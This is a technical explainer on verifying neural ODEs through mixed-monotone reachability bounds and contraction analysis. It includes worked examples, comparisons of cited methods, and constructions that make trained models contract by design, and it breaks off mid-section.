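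Another option is to train a network that comes with a decomposition. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) make the network a difference of two monotone networks and add the size of the resulting output box to the training loss. Computing the box then takes two forward passes. Its size depends heavily on the choice of the two parts. For example, writing the tent function as x − 2 max(x − 1, 0) gives a bound of −2 to 2, twice as wide as the one above. Fingerhut et al. also prove that no such difference can give a box smaller than the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. For the tent this is 2, so −1 to 1 is the tightest bound such a difference can give.

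In tests by Fingerhut and colleagues, training brought the box to within 0.5% of this limit. They report no loss of accuracy, but their results for a pendulum show a small one. With three layers, their model explained 98.8% of the variation, against 99.4% for an unconstrained network. They tested feedforward networks, but the construction should carry over to a vector field. With f(x) = −Dx + P(x) − Q(x), where P and Q are monotone, the lower corner would follow −Dℓ + P(ℓ) − Q(u), and no tube or Jacobian bounds would be needed.

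### The sign-flipped network, and why boxes shrink

In the flipped network, the second unit lowers the first, so the lower bound on x₁ has to use the upper bound on x₂, and vice versa:

dℓ₁/dt = −ℓ₁ + 0.5 tanh(ℓ₁) − 0.4 tanh(u₂)

du₁/dt = −u₁ + 0.5 tanh(u₁) − 0.4 tanh(ℓ₂)

ℓ₂ and u₂ each follow the network's equation for x₂, evaluated at a separate copy of the state. The off-diagonal signs are the same at every state, so no tube is needed.

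Suppose the inputs fill a box of side 0.2 centred on the origin. At t = 1, the bounding system gives a box with sides of about 0.170 and 0.126. The smallest box that contains the true outputs has sides of about 0.160 and 0.117, so the bound is 6% to 8% too wide. Running the flipped network from only the lowest and highest corners of the input box would give a bound that misses some outputs, because those two runs end with x₁ = ±0.037, while the input (0.1, −0.1) ends with x₁ = 0.080.

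The bound gets looser over time. Because the box is symmetric about zero, u₂ = −ℓ₂, so −0.4 tanh(ℓ₂) = 0.4 tanh(u₂), and the upper corner moves exactly as a state of the original network would. Near the origin, the original network decays at a rate of 0.3 and the flipped network at 0.6, so by t = 5 the bound on x₁ is almost three times too wide. This happens because the bounding system includes the strength of the inhibition but omits the cancellation it causes.

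We can also bound the sides without integrating anything. Let w₁ = u₁ − ℓ₁ and w₂ = u₂ − ℓ₂. Since tanh never increases a distance,

dw₁/dt ≤ −w₁ + 0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂

dw₂/dt ≤ −w₂ + 0.2w₁ + 0.3w₂

These are the same inequalities that |x₁| and |x₂| satisfied in the first section, so the longer side shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.1t). At t = 1 it is at most 0.2 exp(−0.1), or about 0.181. This bound holds for a box of initial side 0.2 anywhere in the plane.

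The calculation adds each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If the total is at most −c in every row, at every state, the model contracts at rate c in the maximum norm. The length of a box's longest side is the maximum-norm distance between its opposite corners, so the box shrinks at the same rate unless an entry changes sign, which would require a correction.

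Contraction in the ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't have this effect. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 2x₂, dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂ rotates the plane while shrinking all distances by a factor of exp(−t). By t = 1, a square of side 0.2 has become a smaller, tilted square that fits in an upright box of side 0.10. But the sides of a bounding box tracked through time obey dw/dt = −w + 2w and grow to 0.54, because an upright box can't turn with the set inside it and has to keep expanding to cover the corners. Dividing the input box into smaller boxes reduces the excess, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses contraction to guide the division.

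### Tests on neural ODEs

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, applied the four-step method to two small models. One is a two-dimensional neural ODE that models a spiral, run to T = 1. The other has five dimensions and models a system with an attracting fixed point, run to T = 2. They tried three variants:

- The single-step variant integrates the bounding system once, from 0 to T.
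- The incremental variant divides the time into short steps and uses the box from each step as the input to the next.
- The boundary variant starts from the faces of the input box, which is enough for the reasons given in the previous section.

They compared these with CORA and NNV 2.0, two tools that use more flexible shapes than boxes. In the table, lower is better throughout, and the looseness scores are for the first two coordinates:

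| Method | Time, spiral | Looseness, spiral | Time, fixed point | Looseness, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed monotonicity, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 |
| CORA, full set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 |
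| NNV 2.0, full set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 |

The single-step variant was about 30 times faster than CORA's full-set run on the spiral and 16 times faster on the five-dimensional model. The 131-fold speed-up that Sayed and colleagues also report is relative to CORA's much slower boundary run. On the spiral, the box was far looser than CORA's or NNV's result, as expected for a rotating flow. On the five-dimensional model, it was tighter than NNV's result, and much tighter in the third and fourth coordinates (2.30 against 8.74).

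The incremental variant took up to 96 times as long as the single-step one and didn't tighten the bounds. This is expected if g stays the same from step to step, because stopping an integration and restarting it from the same point doesn't change the solution. To get a tighter result, the method would have to recompute the Jacobian bounds for each short stretch of the tube. The boundary variant halved the looseness on the spiral model and made no difference on the other model.

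Sayed and colleagues also tested a version that bounds the derivative of the flow map instead of the derivative of f. Its looseness was 12.14 on the spiral in a single step, about half that of the ordinary method, but 33.57 on the five-dimensional model.

Sayed and colleagues recommend their approach for high-dimensional and real-time applications. The speed is encouraging, and doubling the number of dimensions adds only modest computation, but we can't judge from tests in two and five dimensions how loose the boxes become in fifty. For now, the method seems most useful as a quick first check. If the loose box lies within the safe limits, a slower tool isn't needed. Otherwise, one can split the input box and try again, as Sayed's planned verifier would do.

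Whether the resulting box is a proof depends on two other calculations, one of which is the tube. In this method an outside tool computes the tube, so the Jacobian bounds are only as reliable as that tool, and a fair comparison of speeds would include its running time. One can avoid the outside tool by guessing a region, bounding the Jacobian over it and checking that the resulting boxes stay strictly inside the region until time T. If they do, no trajectory can have left the region, so the guess was valid.

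The other is the numerical integration of the bounding system, which is only approximate. In the original two-unit network, a single Euler step of length 1 moves the corner (1, 1) to (0.69, 0.38), but its true output is (0.74, 0.57). The computed box would therefore exclude the output of one of the two inputs used to build it. A good solver makes a far smaller error, but a strict guarantee still requires proving a bound on the error and widening the box by that bound on every side.

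## What is contraction, and how is it tested on a trained network?

In the previous section, the two-unit network's bounding boxes shrank because the negative diagonal entry in each row of its Jacobian was larger in absolute value than the other entry. Contraction extends this calculation to other ways of measuring distance and applies it directly to trajectories, without boxes.

### The central inequality

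Start two copies of the model a tiny displacement δ apart, so that dδ/dt = J(x(t)) δ. After a short time h, the displacement is approximately (I + hJ)δ. Its length has grown by a factor of at most ‖I + hJ‖, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The growth per unit of time is therefore at most (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h. As h shrinks to zero, this ratio approaches a limit, the logarithmic norm:

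μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0

Many papers call the logarithmic norm the matrix measure. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) notes that it never exceeds the ordinary norm of J and that it can be negative. For dx/dt = −x, the matrix measure is −1, while the ordinary norm, which Gronwall's bound uses, is 1.

The length of the displacement then obeys

d|δ|/dt ≤ μ(J(x(t))) |δ|.

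If μ(J(x)) is at most −c at every state, every tiny displacement shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct).

The same holds for trajectories that start far apart. Draw a straight line between the two starting states and let every point on it follow the flow. The line turns into a curve, and each short piece of the curve shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct). The distance between the ends can't exceed the length of the curve, so

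|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ exp(−ct) |x(0) − y(0)|.

Often μ is negative only in part of the state space, and then the whole curve joining two trajectories has to stay in that part. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, warns that it isn't enough for the two trajectories alone to stay there. It is sufficient for both to start in a convex region where μ is negative and which no trajectory leaves. The single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) shows why the curve matters. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x is at most −0.16 wherever |x| ≥ 1, and trajectories that start there stay there. But trajectories that start at 1 and −1 move apart, from a distance of 2 to about 3.8, because the line between them crosses the area around 0, where nearby trajectories separate.

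### Choosing a norm

Each way of measuring distance has its own logarithmic norm. The table shows the largest value over all states of the two-unit network:

| Distance | Formula for μ(J) | Original | Sign-flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 | −0.284 | −0.459 |
| Maximum norm | diagonal entry plus absolute values of the rest of its row, for the worst row | −0.1 | −0.1 |
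| Sum of absolute differences (1-norm) | the same, for the worst column | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Finding the Euclidean value requires checking only four matrices, because the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is a convex function of the slopes d₁ and d₂ and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the square of possible slopes. For the original network, the largest eigenvalues at the four corners are −0.284 (both slopes 1), −0.481, −0.6 and −1.

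At T = 1, differences between inputs have therefore shrunk to at most 0.75 of their original size in Euclidean distance and 0.90 in the maximum norm. Under Gronwall's bound, they could have grown fourfold. The Euclidean bound is almost exact. It is 0.7529, and the displacement that shrinks least near the origin ends at 0.7526 of its original length. In the maximum norm, the worst case near the origin is about 0.85, compared with the bound of 0.90.

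No norm can give a contraction rate above 0.3 for the original network. *Matrix Measure Flows* (2022) explains that a matrix's logarithmic norms can't be smaller than the largest real part of its eigenvalues. At the origin, that largest real part is −0.3. The 1-norm gives a rate of exactly 0.3.

We can also weight the coordinates. If R is an invertible matrix and we measure a displacement by |Rδ|, its logarithmic norm is μ(RJR⁻¹). For Euclidean distance it is common to write P = RᵀR, so that the weighted length is √(δᵀPδ). The model then contracts at rate c if

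PJ + JᵀP + 2cP

has no positive eigenvalue at any state. With P = diag(1, 2), the two-unit network contracts at the full rate of 0.3.

However, a bound in a weighted norm is weaker after we convert it back to ordinary distance. If the eigenvalues of P lie between a and b, the converted bound is

|δ(t)| ≤ √(b/a) exp(−ct) |δ(0)|.

The factor √(b/a) is the overshoot constant. Here it is √2, so the weighted bound at T = 1 is 1.05, worse than the unweighted 0.75. The weighted bound has the faster rate, but it becomes the smaller of the two only after about t = 21. A published contraction rate is therefore of little use for judging a model with a short T unless the norm is also given.

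### What follows from contraction

If f doesn't change with time, a contracting neural ODE has exactly one equilibrium. The gap between a trajectory and a copy of itself that started a moment later shrinks as exp(−ct), so the trajectory's speed does too. It therefore travels a total distance of at most |f(x(0))|/c and converges to a point where f is zero. There can't be a second such point, because trajectories resting at the two points would never approach each other.

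The inequality also holds when f depends on time, for example when the network receives a changing input. There may then be no equilibrium, but all trajectories still converge to each other. In the two-unit network, the distance between any two trajectories at least halves every 2.4 units of time.

**A contracting model settles into a periodic response to periodic input.** If the input repeats with period p, the map from the state at the start of one period to the state at the start of the next shrinks distances by a factor of at least exp(cp). By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point. The trajectory from that point repeats every period, and all others converge to it. If a model doesn't contract, its long-run response can depend on its starting state. For example, under a weak periodic input, the single unit above can oscillate around either 1.9 or −1.9.

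**A bounded effect of disturbances.** Suppose a disturbance of size at most d keeps pushing one copy of the model but not the other. The distance r between them obeys dr/dt ≤ −cr + d, so

r(t) ≤ exp(−ct) r(0) + (d/c)(1 − exp(−ct)).

In the long run, the disturbance moves the state by at most d/c. In the two-unit network, this limit is 0.035 for a disturbance with Euclidean norm 0.01, and a constant disturbance of that size in the worst direction moves the state by about 0.034.

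The disturbance can also be the movement of the equilibrium itself. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, considers a vector field f with a parameter that drifts at a speed of at most v. Each unit of change in the parameter changes f by at most ℓ. If the contraction rate is c, the equilibrium moves at a speed of at most ℓv/c, and the state eventually follows it with an error of at most ℓv/c², so halving c quadruples the error bound.

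When a neural ODE models a physical process, d can be the error in its learned vector field. If the learned field contracts at rate c and differs from the true one by at most d along the real trajectory, predictions eventually stay within d/c of that trajectory. The real process may still not contract. To show that it does, Preciado also requires a bound on the error in the Jacobian, which is harder to get. An error of 0.001 sin(1000x) in the vector field is tiny, but its slope reaches 1, enough to cancel a contraction rate of 0.3.

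All these results require c > 0. If we only know that μ(J) ≤ 0, the model is weakly contracting, meaning that distances between trajectories never grow but may not shrink. For example, the rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ preserves all distances. A weakly contracting model can have many equilibria or none, and a persistent disturbance can push its state further and further away. Weak contraction can still guarantee convergence when combined with other properties. Bullo and colleagues describe a network that reconstructs a signal from a few components, and it is guaranteed to converge when it contracts weakly everywhere and strongly near its equilibrium, which it does under certain conditions.

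### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

A simpler test would be to check that every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. The linear system dx/dt = Ax with

A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]]

passes this test, because both eigenvalues are −1. All its trajectories converge to the origin, so it is asymptotically stable. But the start (0, 1) moves to about (3.68, 0.37) by t = 1, which is 3.7 times as far from the origin. The second coordinate feeds into the first ten times as strongly as the first decays. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of A is 4, so it correctly warns that distances can grow at first. A classifier with T = 1 would read its output near the peak of this growth.

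Weighting differences in the second coordinate ten times as heavily lowers the logarithmic norm to −0.5, which restores contraction. The overshoot constant is then 10, so the bound in ordinary distance is 10 exp(−0.5t), which drops below 1 only at about t = 4.6. Heavier weights bring the rate closer to 1 but also increase the overshoot constant.

If J changes with time, negative eigenvalues don't guarantee that displacements eventually shrink. Suppose J alternates between A and its transpose, spending one unit of time on each. Both matrices have eigenvalues of −1, but the displacement (0, 1) goes to (3.68, 0.37) and then to (1.35, 13.7), and keeps growing by a similar factor every cycle. The Jacobian of a neural ODE changes along each trajectory even if the weights are constant, because the slopes of the activation functions depend on the state.

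*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a network in which this matters. The network is dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + u), where Ψ applies an activation function to each unit, u is an input, and W = [[0, 4], [−4, 0]]. Both eigenvalues of J have real part −1 whatever the slopes of the activation functions are. But when the first unit's slope is 1 and the second's is 0, contraction requires P to weight the second coordinate more than four times as heavily as the first. When the slopes swap, it requires the reverse, so no fixed P satisfies both conditions.

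With ReLU activations and no input, this network converges to the origin from every starting state. But an input that switches the two units on and off in turn, for one unit of time each, makes some small differences between states grow about 1.9-fold per cycle. So asymptotic stability without input, unlike contraction, doesn't guarantee that the effect of a model's starting state fades when the model receives input.

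### Interval bounds on the Jacobian

Nobody can check J at every state of a trained network, so practical tests bound μ(J) over all states at once. The simplest test computes an interval for each entry of J that contains the entry's values throughout a region. In the maximum norm, each row's bound is the upper end of its diagonal interval plus the largest absolute value in each of its other intervals. If every row's bound is at most −c, the model contracts at rate c in that region, provided the connecting curves stay there.

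This is a proof if the intervals are valid. It takes little computation, so it can handle networks with thousands of units, but it assumes that all entries can take their worst values at the same time. In the sign-flipped network, J₁₂ ranges from −0.4 to 0 and J₂₁ from 0 to 0.2. At full slopes the two entries partly cancel, but the intervals also allow −0.4 together with 0, which no state produces. The provable Euclidean rate falls from 0.459 to 0.376.

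The gap between the row test and the eigenvalue condition grows with the number of units. For 64 units with decay rate 1 and independent random weights with standard deviation s/8, the largest real part of the weight matrix's eigenvalues is about s. With all slopes at 1, the eigenvalues of J therefore have negative real parts until s reaches about 1. But the absolute weights in a typical row add up to about 6.4s, so the row test fails once s exceeds about 0.16.

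Weighting the coordinates can give a better contraction rate. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) gives linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently, for finding the best rate and weights in the 1-norm or maximum norm. They apply to several single-layer models, including the type used in the two-unit example. In that example, dividing differences in x₁ by 2 before taking the maximum raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.3. For the 64 random units, no choice of weights helps much, because every row and column has about the same total.

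Bullo and colleagues also describe a tighter version for proving convergence to one known trajectory. When bounding the Jacobian, it fixes some coordinates at their values on that trajectory, which narrows the intervals. On a model of a robot arm, it gave much tighter bounds on the reachable states than existing methods. The result applies only to distances from the chosen trajectory, so it is weaker than contraction between every pair of trajectories.

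### The worst case over activation slopes

Intervals don't capture how a unit's slope affects several entries of J together. In *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) account for this dependence in models of the form dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where σ is an activation function with slopes between m and 1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes, and they look for the D that maximizes the Euclidean logarithmic norm of DA. If the maximum is μ*, the flow stretches distances by a factor of at most exp(μ*T).

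The logarithmic norm with every slope at its maximum is a poor guide to this worst case. For A = [[−1, k], [−k, −1]], it is −1 for every k when both slopes are 1. But with k = 10, the model stops contracting when one slope is 1 and the other falls below 0.82.

The largest value always occurs at some combination of extreme slopes, each either m or 1. With 64 units there are about 18 billion billion combinations, so Guglielmi and colleagues search for the worst one step by step:

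1. Start with some slopes D and compute v, the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA.
2. For each unit i, multiply vᵢ by the i-th entry of Av. Raise the unit's slope if the product is positive and lower it if the product is negative, staying between m and 1.
3. Repeat until no change increases the eigenvalue.

An outer loop then searches for the smallest minimum slope m at which the model is still weakly contracting, which took about five rounds on average. Guglielmi and colleagues ran the calculation after every training step of a digit classifier with a 64-dimensional neural ODE, so it is fast enough for models of that size. They also extended it to vector fields with several layers and to weights that change with time. When the weights change with time, the total stretch depends on the integral of μ over time, so contraction at some moments can compensate for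 expansion at others.

The search can stop at a combination that is only the worst among its neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, with three units, it can stop at three combinations, with values of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. Stopping at the last one would give a maximum stretch of 2.3 at T = 1, when the valid bound is 3.1. The method therefore gives a good estimate, but not a proof unless one checks every combination or bounds the maximum from above in some other way.

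Even the exact maximum can be too pessimistic, because the worst slopes may not occur along any trajectory. Ordinary trained classifiers tend to fail the test. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues report in *Stability of neural ordinary differential equations* that the maximum is positive and "not small" in applications such as image classification. When the maximum is positive, the test can't rule out expansion, but expansion may not happen on real inputs. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* adds that forcing the maximum down can reduce accuracy.

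### Linear matrix inequalities

A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to have no positive eigenvalue. Solvers can find values of the unknowns that satisfy it or show that none exist. This can give an upper bound on the worst case over all slopes and a choice of the weighting P at the same time.

For a model such as dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), let Δx be the difference between two states and Δψ the difference between their tanh values. Contraction at rate c in the norm given by P means that

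Δxᵀ P(−Δx + WΔψ) + c ΔxᵀPΔx ≤ 0.

Because the slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, Δψᵢ(Δxᵢ − Δψᵢ) is never negative for any unit i. We can multiply each of these products by a positive number qᵢ and add them to the left-hand side. If the new total is still at most zero for every Δx and Δψ, the original inequality must hold too. With the numbers qᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Q, the condition is that the matrix

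[[−2(1 − c)P, PW + Q], [WᵀP + Q, −2Q]]

has no positive eigenvalue. For given W and c, this is linear in P and Q.

Gokhale and colleagues derive conditions of this kind for two common single-layer models, in continuous and discrete time. They improve on earlier conditions partly by using the fact that activation functions such as tanh and ReLU never decrease. For example, dx/dt = −x − 5 tanh(x) contracts at rate 1 because the derivative of the right-hand side is never above −1. If we knew only that the activation's slope lies between −1 and 1, we would have to allow for a derivative as high as 4, and could not conclude that the system contracts.

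The paper calls its conditions sharp, and for symmetric W they give the best possible rate, which is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of W when that eigenvalue is between 0 and 1. The two-unit network's W isn't symmetric, but rescaling one coordinate makes it symmetric, and the conditions then give the full rate of 0.3. For a general W, the conditions are sufficient, but a network that doesn't meet them might still contract.

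A solution to the inequality is a proof of contraction for all states, provided someone checks the solver's rounding errors. The main limit is network size, because the computation general-purpose solvers need rises steeply with the number of free entries in P, which is 2,080 for 64 units and about 500,000 for 1,000. The control example in Gokhale and colleagues' paper has eight units. The paper's image classifiers are much larger, but their weights are constructed to satisfy the inequality, so it doesn't have to be solved after training. The conditions also cover only vector fields with one layer of activations. Deeper ones need a larger inequality with separate multipliers for each layer.

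### Learned contraction metrics

Some models need different weights in different places. A contraction metric is a weighting M(x) that changes with the state, and the condition becomes that

dM/dt + JᵀM + MJ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue, where dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. Since it is hard to guess a suitable M, researchers train a neural network to represent it. Low training loss only shows that the condition holds at the sampled states, so a separate program has to verify it everywhere else.

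Preciado's verifier evaluates the condition on a grid. If the tested quantity can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within τ of a grid point, a value of at most −Lτ at every grid point proves that the quantity is never positive. When a point fails, the program adds it to the training data and tries again. The method rounds all calculations in the safe direction, so it never accepts an invalid metric, but it can reject a valid one whose margin is too small for the grid. Training can then stall if the loss requires a smaller margin than the verifier does, because the loss is already zero and no longer improves the metric.

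Grids are practical only when there are few dimensions. With 101 points per axis, a grid has about 10,000 points in two dimensions, a million in three and a trillion in six. Preciado's experiments include verification in three dimensions.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, use a neural network verifier called α,β-CROWN instead of a grid. It computes linear bounds on the output over a region and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. Their condition compares each state directly with its neighbours after one time step, so it needs no Jacobian and also works for ReLU networks. They tested it on four systems with two state variables each. For each system they first found a region from which all trajectories converge to an equilibrium, and then measured how much of it they could prove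 to be contracting:

| System | Learned metric | Constant metric | Verification time, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, reversed | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 h |

The learned metrics covered most of each region, so the method is not very conservative on these systems. The comparison with the constant metric probably overstates their advantage, because the constant metric came from an existing stability proof and Li and colleagues didn't optimise it for contraction. The proofs also concern Euler steps of length 0.05, so they don't automatically apply to the underlying differential equations.

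Preciado's results give another reason to try constant metrics first. One of his benchmarks is dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², with both coordinates between −2 and 2. Euclidean distance doesn't show contraction throughout this region because μ(J) is −1 + |x₁|, which is positive when |x₁| exceeds 1. Weighting differences in x₁ ten times as heavily makes μ at most −0.8 throughout the region, without any learning. Preciado also verified constant metrics for this benchmark and for the smallest region of a power-grid model.

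## How can contraction be built into a neural ODE?

If a trained network fails the tests in the previous section, its user has to retrain it, and the new version may fail too. One remedy is to penalize violations of the contraction condition in the training loss, but the penalty acts only at the states where training evaluates it, so the condition can still fail between those states or far from the data. Another is to enforce a matrix inequality throughout training, but a solver then has to run repeatedly as the weights change, which takes too long for large networks.

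The constructions below aim to avoid both problems. They compute the vector field from free parameters, using formulas meant to make the system contracting whatever values the parameters take. Gradient descent can then change the parameters freely without losing the guarantee. If training stopped early, the model would still be contracting, although its trajectories might converge to the wrong place.

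### Decay that outweighs the network

The simplest construction is

f(x) = −γx + φ(x),

where φ is a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most γ − c in the chosen norm. The Jacobian is −γI + Dφ, where Dφ is the Jacobian of φ. Its logarithmic norm is −γ + μ(Dφ). Since μ(Dφ) can't exceed the ordinary norm of Dφ, which is at most γ − c, the total is at most −c. The two-unit network has this form with γ = 1. In the maximum norm, W tanh(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, which gives the rate of 0.1 found earlier.

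To train such a model, we leave the weights of φ unconstrained, multiply the norms of its layers to get an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant, and set γ = L + c. We recompute γ whenever the weights change.

*Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* proves that every Lipschitz vector field that contracts weakly in the 1-norm or the maximum norm can be written in this form with c = 0. For the maximum norm, if γ is large enough, every diagonal entry of J + γI is nonnegative, where J is the Jacobian of f. The absolute values of the entries in row i of J + γI then add up to γ plus the row total used to define the logarithmic norm. Weak contraction means that this row total is at most zero, so φ(x) = f(x) + γx has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

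The result doesn't extend to Euclidean distance. The rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ is weakly contracting, but adding γx to its right-hand side gives a map that stretches every vector by √(1 + γ²), which is more than γ.

In practice, the main problem is that a loose bound L makes the model contract too quickly. If L exceeds the true constant by 5, the model contracts at a rate of at least 5, and by T = 1 all differences between inputs have shrunk to less than 1% of their original size. The paper reduces this problem with activation functions such as the absolute value, whose slope always has size 1. It tests the method on only two small problems. In one of them, a model trained on 100 pairs of start and end states reproduced the general behaviour of a simulated four-person opinion network.

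### Working backwards from a matrix inequality

The matrix inequality in the previous section starts from given weights and looks for a weighting P that proves contraction. Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, work in the opposite direction. They choose a solution of such an inequality first and compute the weights from it. Leaving out external inputs, their model is

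dx/dt = Ax + Bw + b

w = σ(v), with v = Cx + Gw + e,

where σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. G has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so each unit in w depends on the state and on earlier units, and a computer can evaluate the units in order. The free parameters are the vectors b and e and four matrices X, R, U and S of suitable sizes. The other matrices follow in four steps:

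1. Compute H = XᵀX + εI and P = RᵀR + εI for a small ε > 0. All eigenvalues of H and P are then at least ε. Split H into blocks H₁₁ (states), H₂₂ (units) and H₁₂ (states against units).
2. Let Λ be half the diagonal of H₂₂. Set G = −Λ⁻¹ times the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal.
3. Set C = Λ⁻¹Uᵀ and B = −P⁻¹(H₁₂ + U).
4. Set A = −½P⁻¹(H₁₁ + S − Sᵀ).

To see why the result always contracts, take two trajectories that differ by Δx, Δv and Δw, and let V = ΔxᵀPΔx be their squared distance in the norm given by P. Stack Δx and Δw into one vector z. Substituting the formulas above gives

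dV/dt = −2 Σ λᵢ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) − zᵀHz,

where λᵢ are the diagonal entries of Λ, which are positive. As in the previous section, no product Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) is negative, so the sum can only make V fall faster. The last term is at most −ε|Δx|². If p is the largest eigenvalue of P, then |Δx|² is at least V/p, so dV/dt ≤ −(ε/p)V. The weighted distance √V therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−εt/2p). An input that varies with time doesn't affect the argument as long as both trajectories receive it, because it cancels in the differences.

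A model with one state and one unit shows how the formulas limit the feedback. Take P = 1 and X = [[1, h], [0, 1]], ignore ε, and write u for the single entry of U. The formulas give

dx/dt = −0.5x − (h + u) σ(2ux/(1 + h²)),

apart from constant terms. The unit opposes the decay most strongly when u = −h/2, where its feedback has strength h²/(2 + 2h²). This is 0.495 for h = 10 and 0.4999995 for h = 1,000. It never reaches 0.5, so no values of h and u can cancel the decay.

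The proof gives a positive rate, but p changes during training and the rate may become very small. Martinelli and colleagues therefore also state the inequality for a rate chosen in advance. They give similar formulas for models that contract and are also dissipative, which means they cannot release more energy than they receive, in a generalised sense of "energy". One version limits how strongly the output reacts to the input. If two runs start from the same state, the squared difference between their outputs, added up over time, is at most g² times the squared difference between their inputs, added up in the same way, for a chosen g.

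Martinelli and colleagues trained a contracting model with about 150 parameters on noisy measurements of a simulated damped pendulum. The training data came from 200 runs, each lasting 3 seconds and sampled at random times, and the test runs lasted 8 seconds. Across ten training sets with different sampling times, the mean squared test error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.009. In their plotted example, a version trained without the contraction constraint became unstable after the 3 seconds covered by the training data, while the contracting model continued to follow the pendulum.

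The constraint helped here because the pendulum was settling towards rest. It would be wrong for swings large enough to carry the pendulum over the top. The pendulum would then come to rest after a full turn, at an angle of 2π instead of 0, but the output of a contracting model always settles at the same value.

This pendulum also shows what the simpler construction can't represent. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* proves that a two-dimensional linear system with complex eigenvalues contracts weakly in some weighted 1-norm or maximum norm exactly when the real part is not positive and the imaginary part is no larger in size than the real part. Near its resting position, the pendulum has eigenvalues of about −1.5 ± 4.2i, so it swings too fast relative to its decay for any two-dimensional model that contracts in such a norm to match it there. Models that contract in a weighted Euclidean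 norm don't have this limit.

### Building the field from its Jacobian

Robots often learn movements from human demonstrations. If someone pushes the robot off its path, it should return to a similar movement. Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, use a network N(x) that outputs a matrix, and define

M(x) = −(N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI).

M(x) is symmetric, and all its eigenvalues are at most −ε. They then integrate it along the straight line from a reference state x₀ to x:

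f(x) = f₀ + ∫₀¹ M(x₀ + s(x − x₀)) (x − x₀) ds,

where f₀ is the velocity at x₀. The intention is that M becomes the Jacobian of f, so that f contracts in Euclidean distance for every setting of the weights.

However, M becomes the Jacobian of f only if it is already the Jacobian of some function, and the construction doesn't enforce this. Let x₀ and f₀ be zero, and let M(x) be the diagonal matrix with entries −(1 + x₂²) and −1. Its eigenvalues never exceed −1, so it has the required form. The integral gives

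dx₁/dt = −x₁(1 + x₂²/3)

dx₂/dt = −x₂.

At the state (6, 1), the true Jacobian is [[−4/3, −4], [0, −1]], whose Euclidean logarithmic norm is 0.84. Nearby trajectories can therefore move apart there.

A weaker guarantee still holds, because the integral equals a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues of at most −ε, multiplied by x − x₀. If f₀ is zero, every trajectory converges to x₀. Otherwise, trajectories end up within a distance |f₀|/ε of it. A trained model may still contract in the region that matters. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues compared paths from nearby starting points on two-dimensional data, and the average distance between the paths fell steadily only with their method. This result doesn't prove anything about paths they didn't test.

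If M really is the Jacobian, it has to be symmetric, so the state always moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface and can't spiral into its resting point as the sign-flipped two-unit network does. *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) adds an antisymmetric part to remove this restriction. It also compares several replacements for the term εI and reports the slowest contraction rate on a grid of states, which was about 0.01 for two of the versions and 0.0001 for the other two. The distance between two trajectories may take 69 units of time to halve at a rate of 0.01 and about 6,900 at 0.0001, so the guarantee is of little use for a short movement.

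### Extended linearisation

Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, avoid the integral by writing the vector field as

f(x) = A(x)(x − x*),

A(x) = −K(x)ᵀK(x) + S(x) − S(x)ᵀ − αI,

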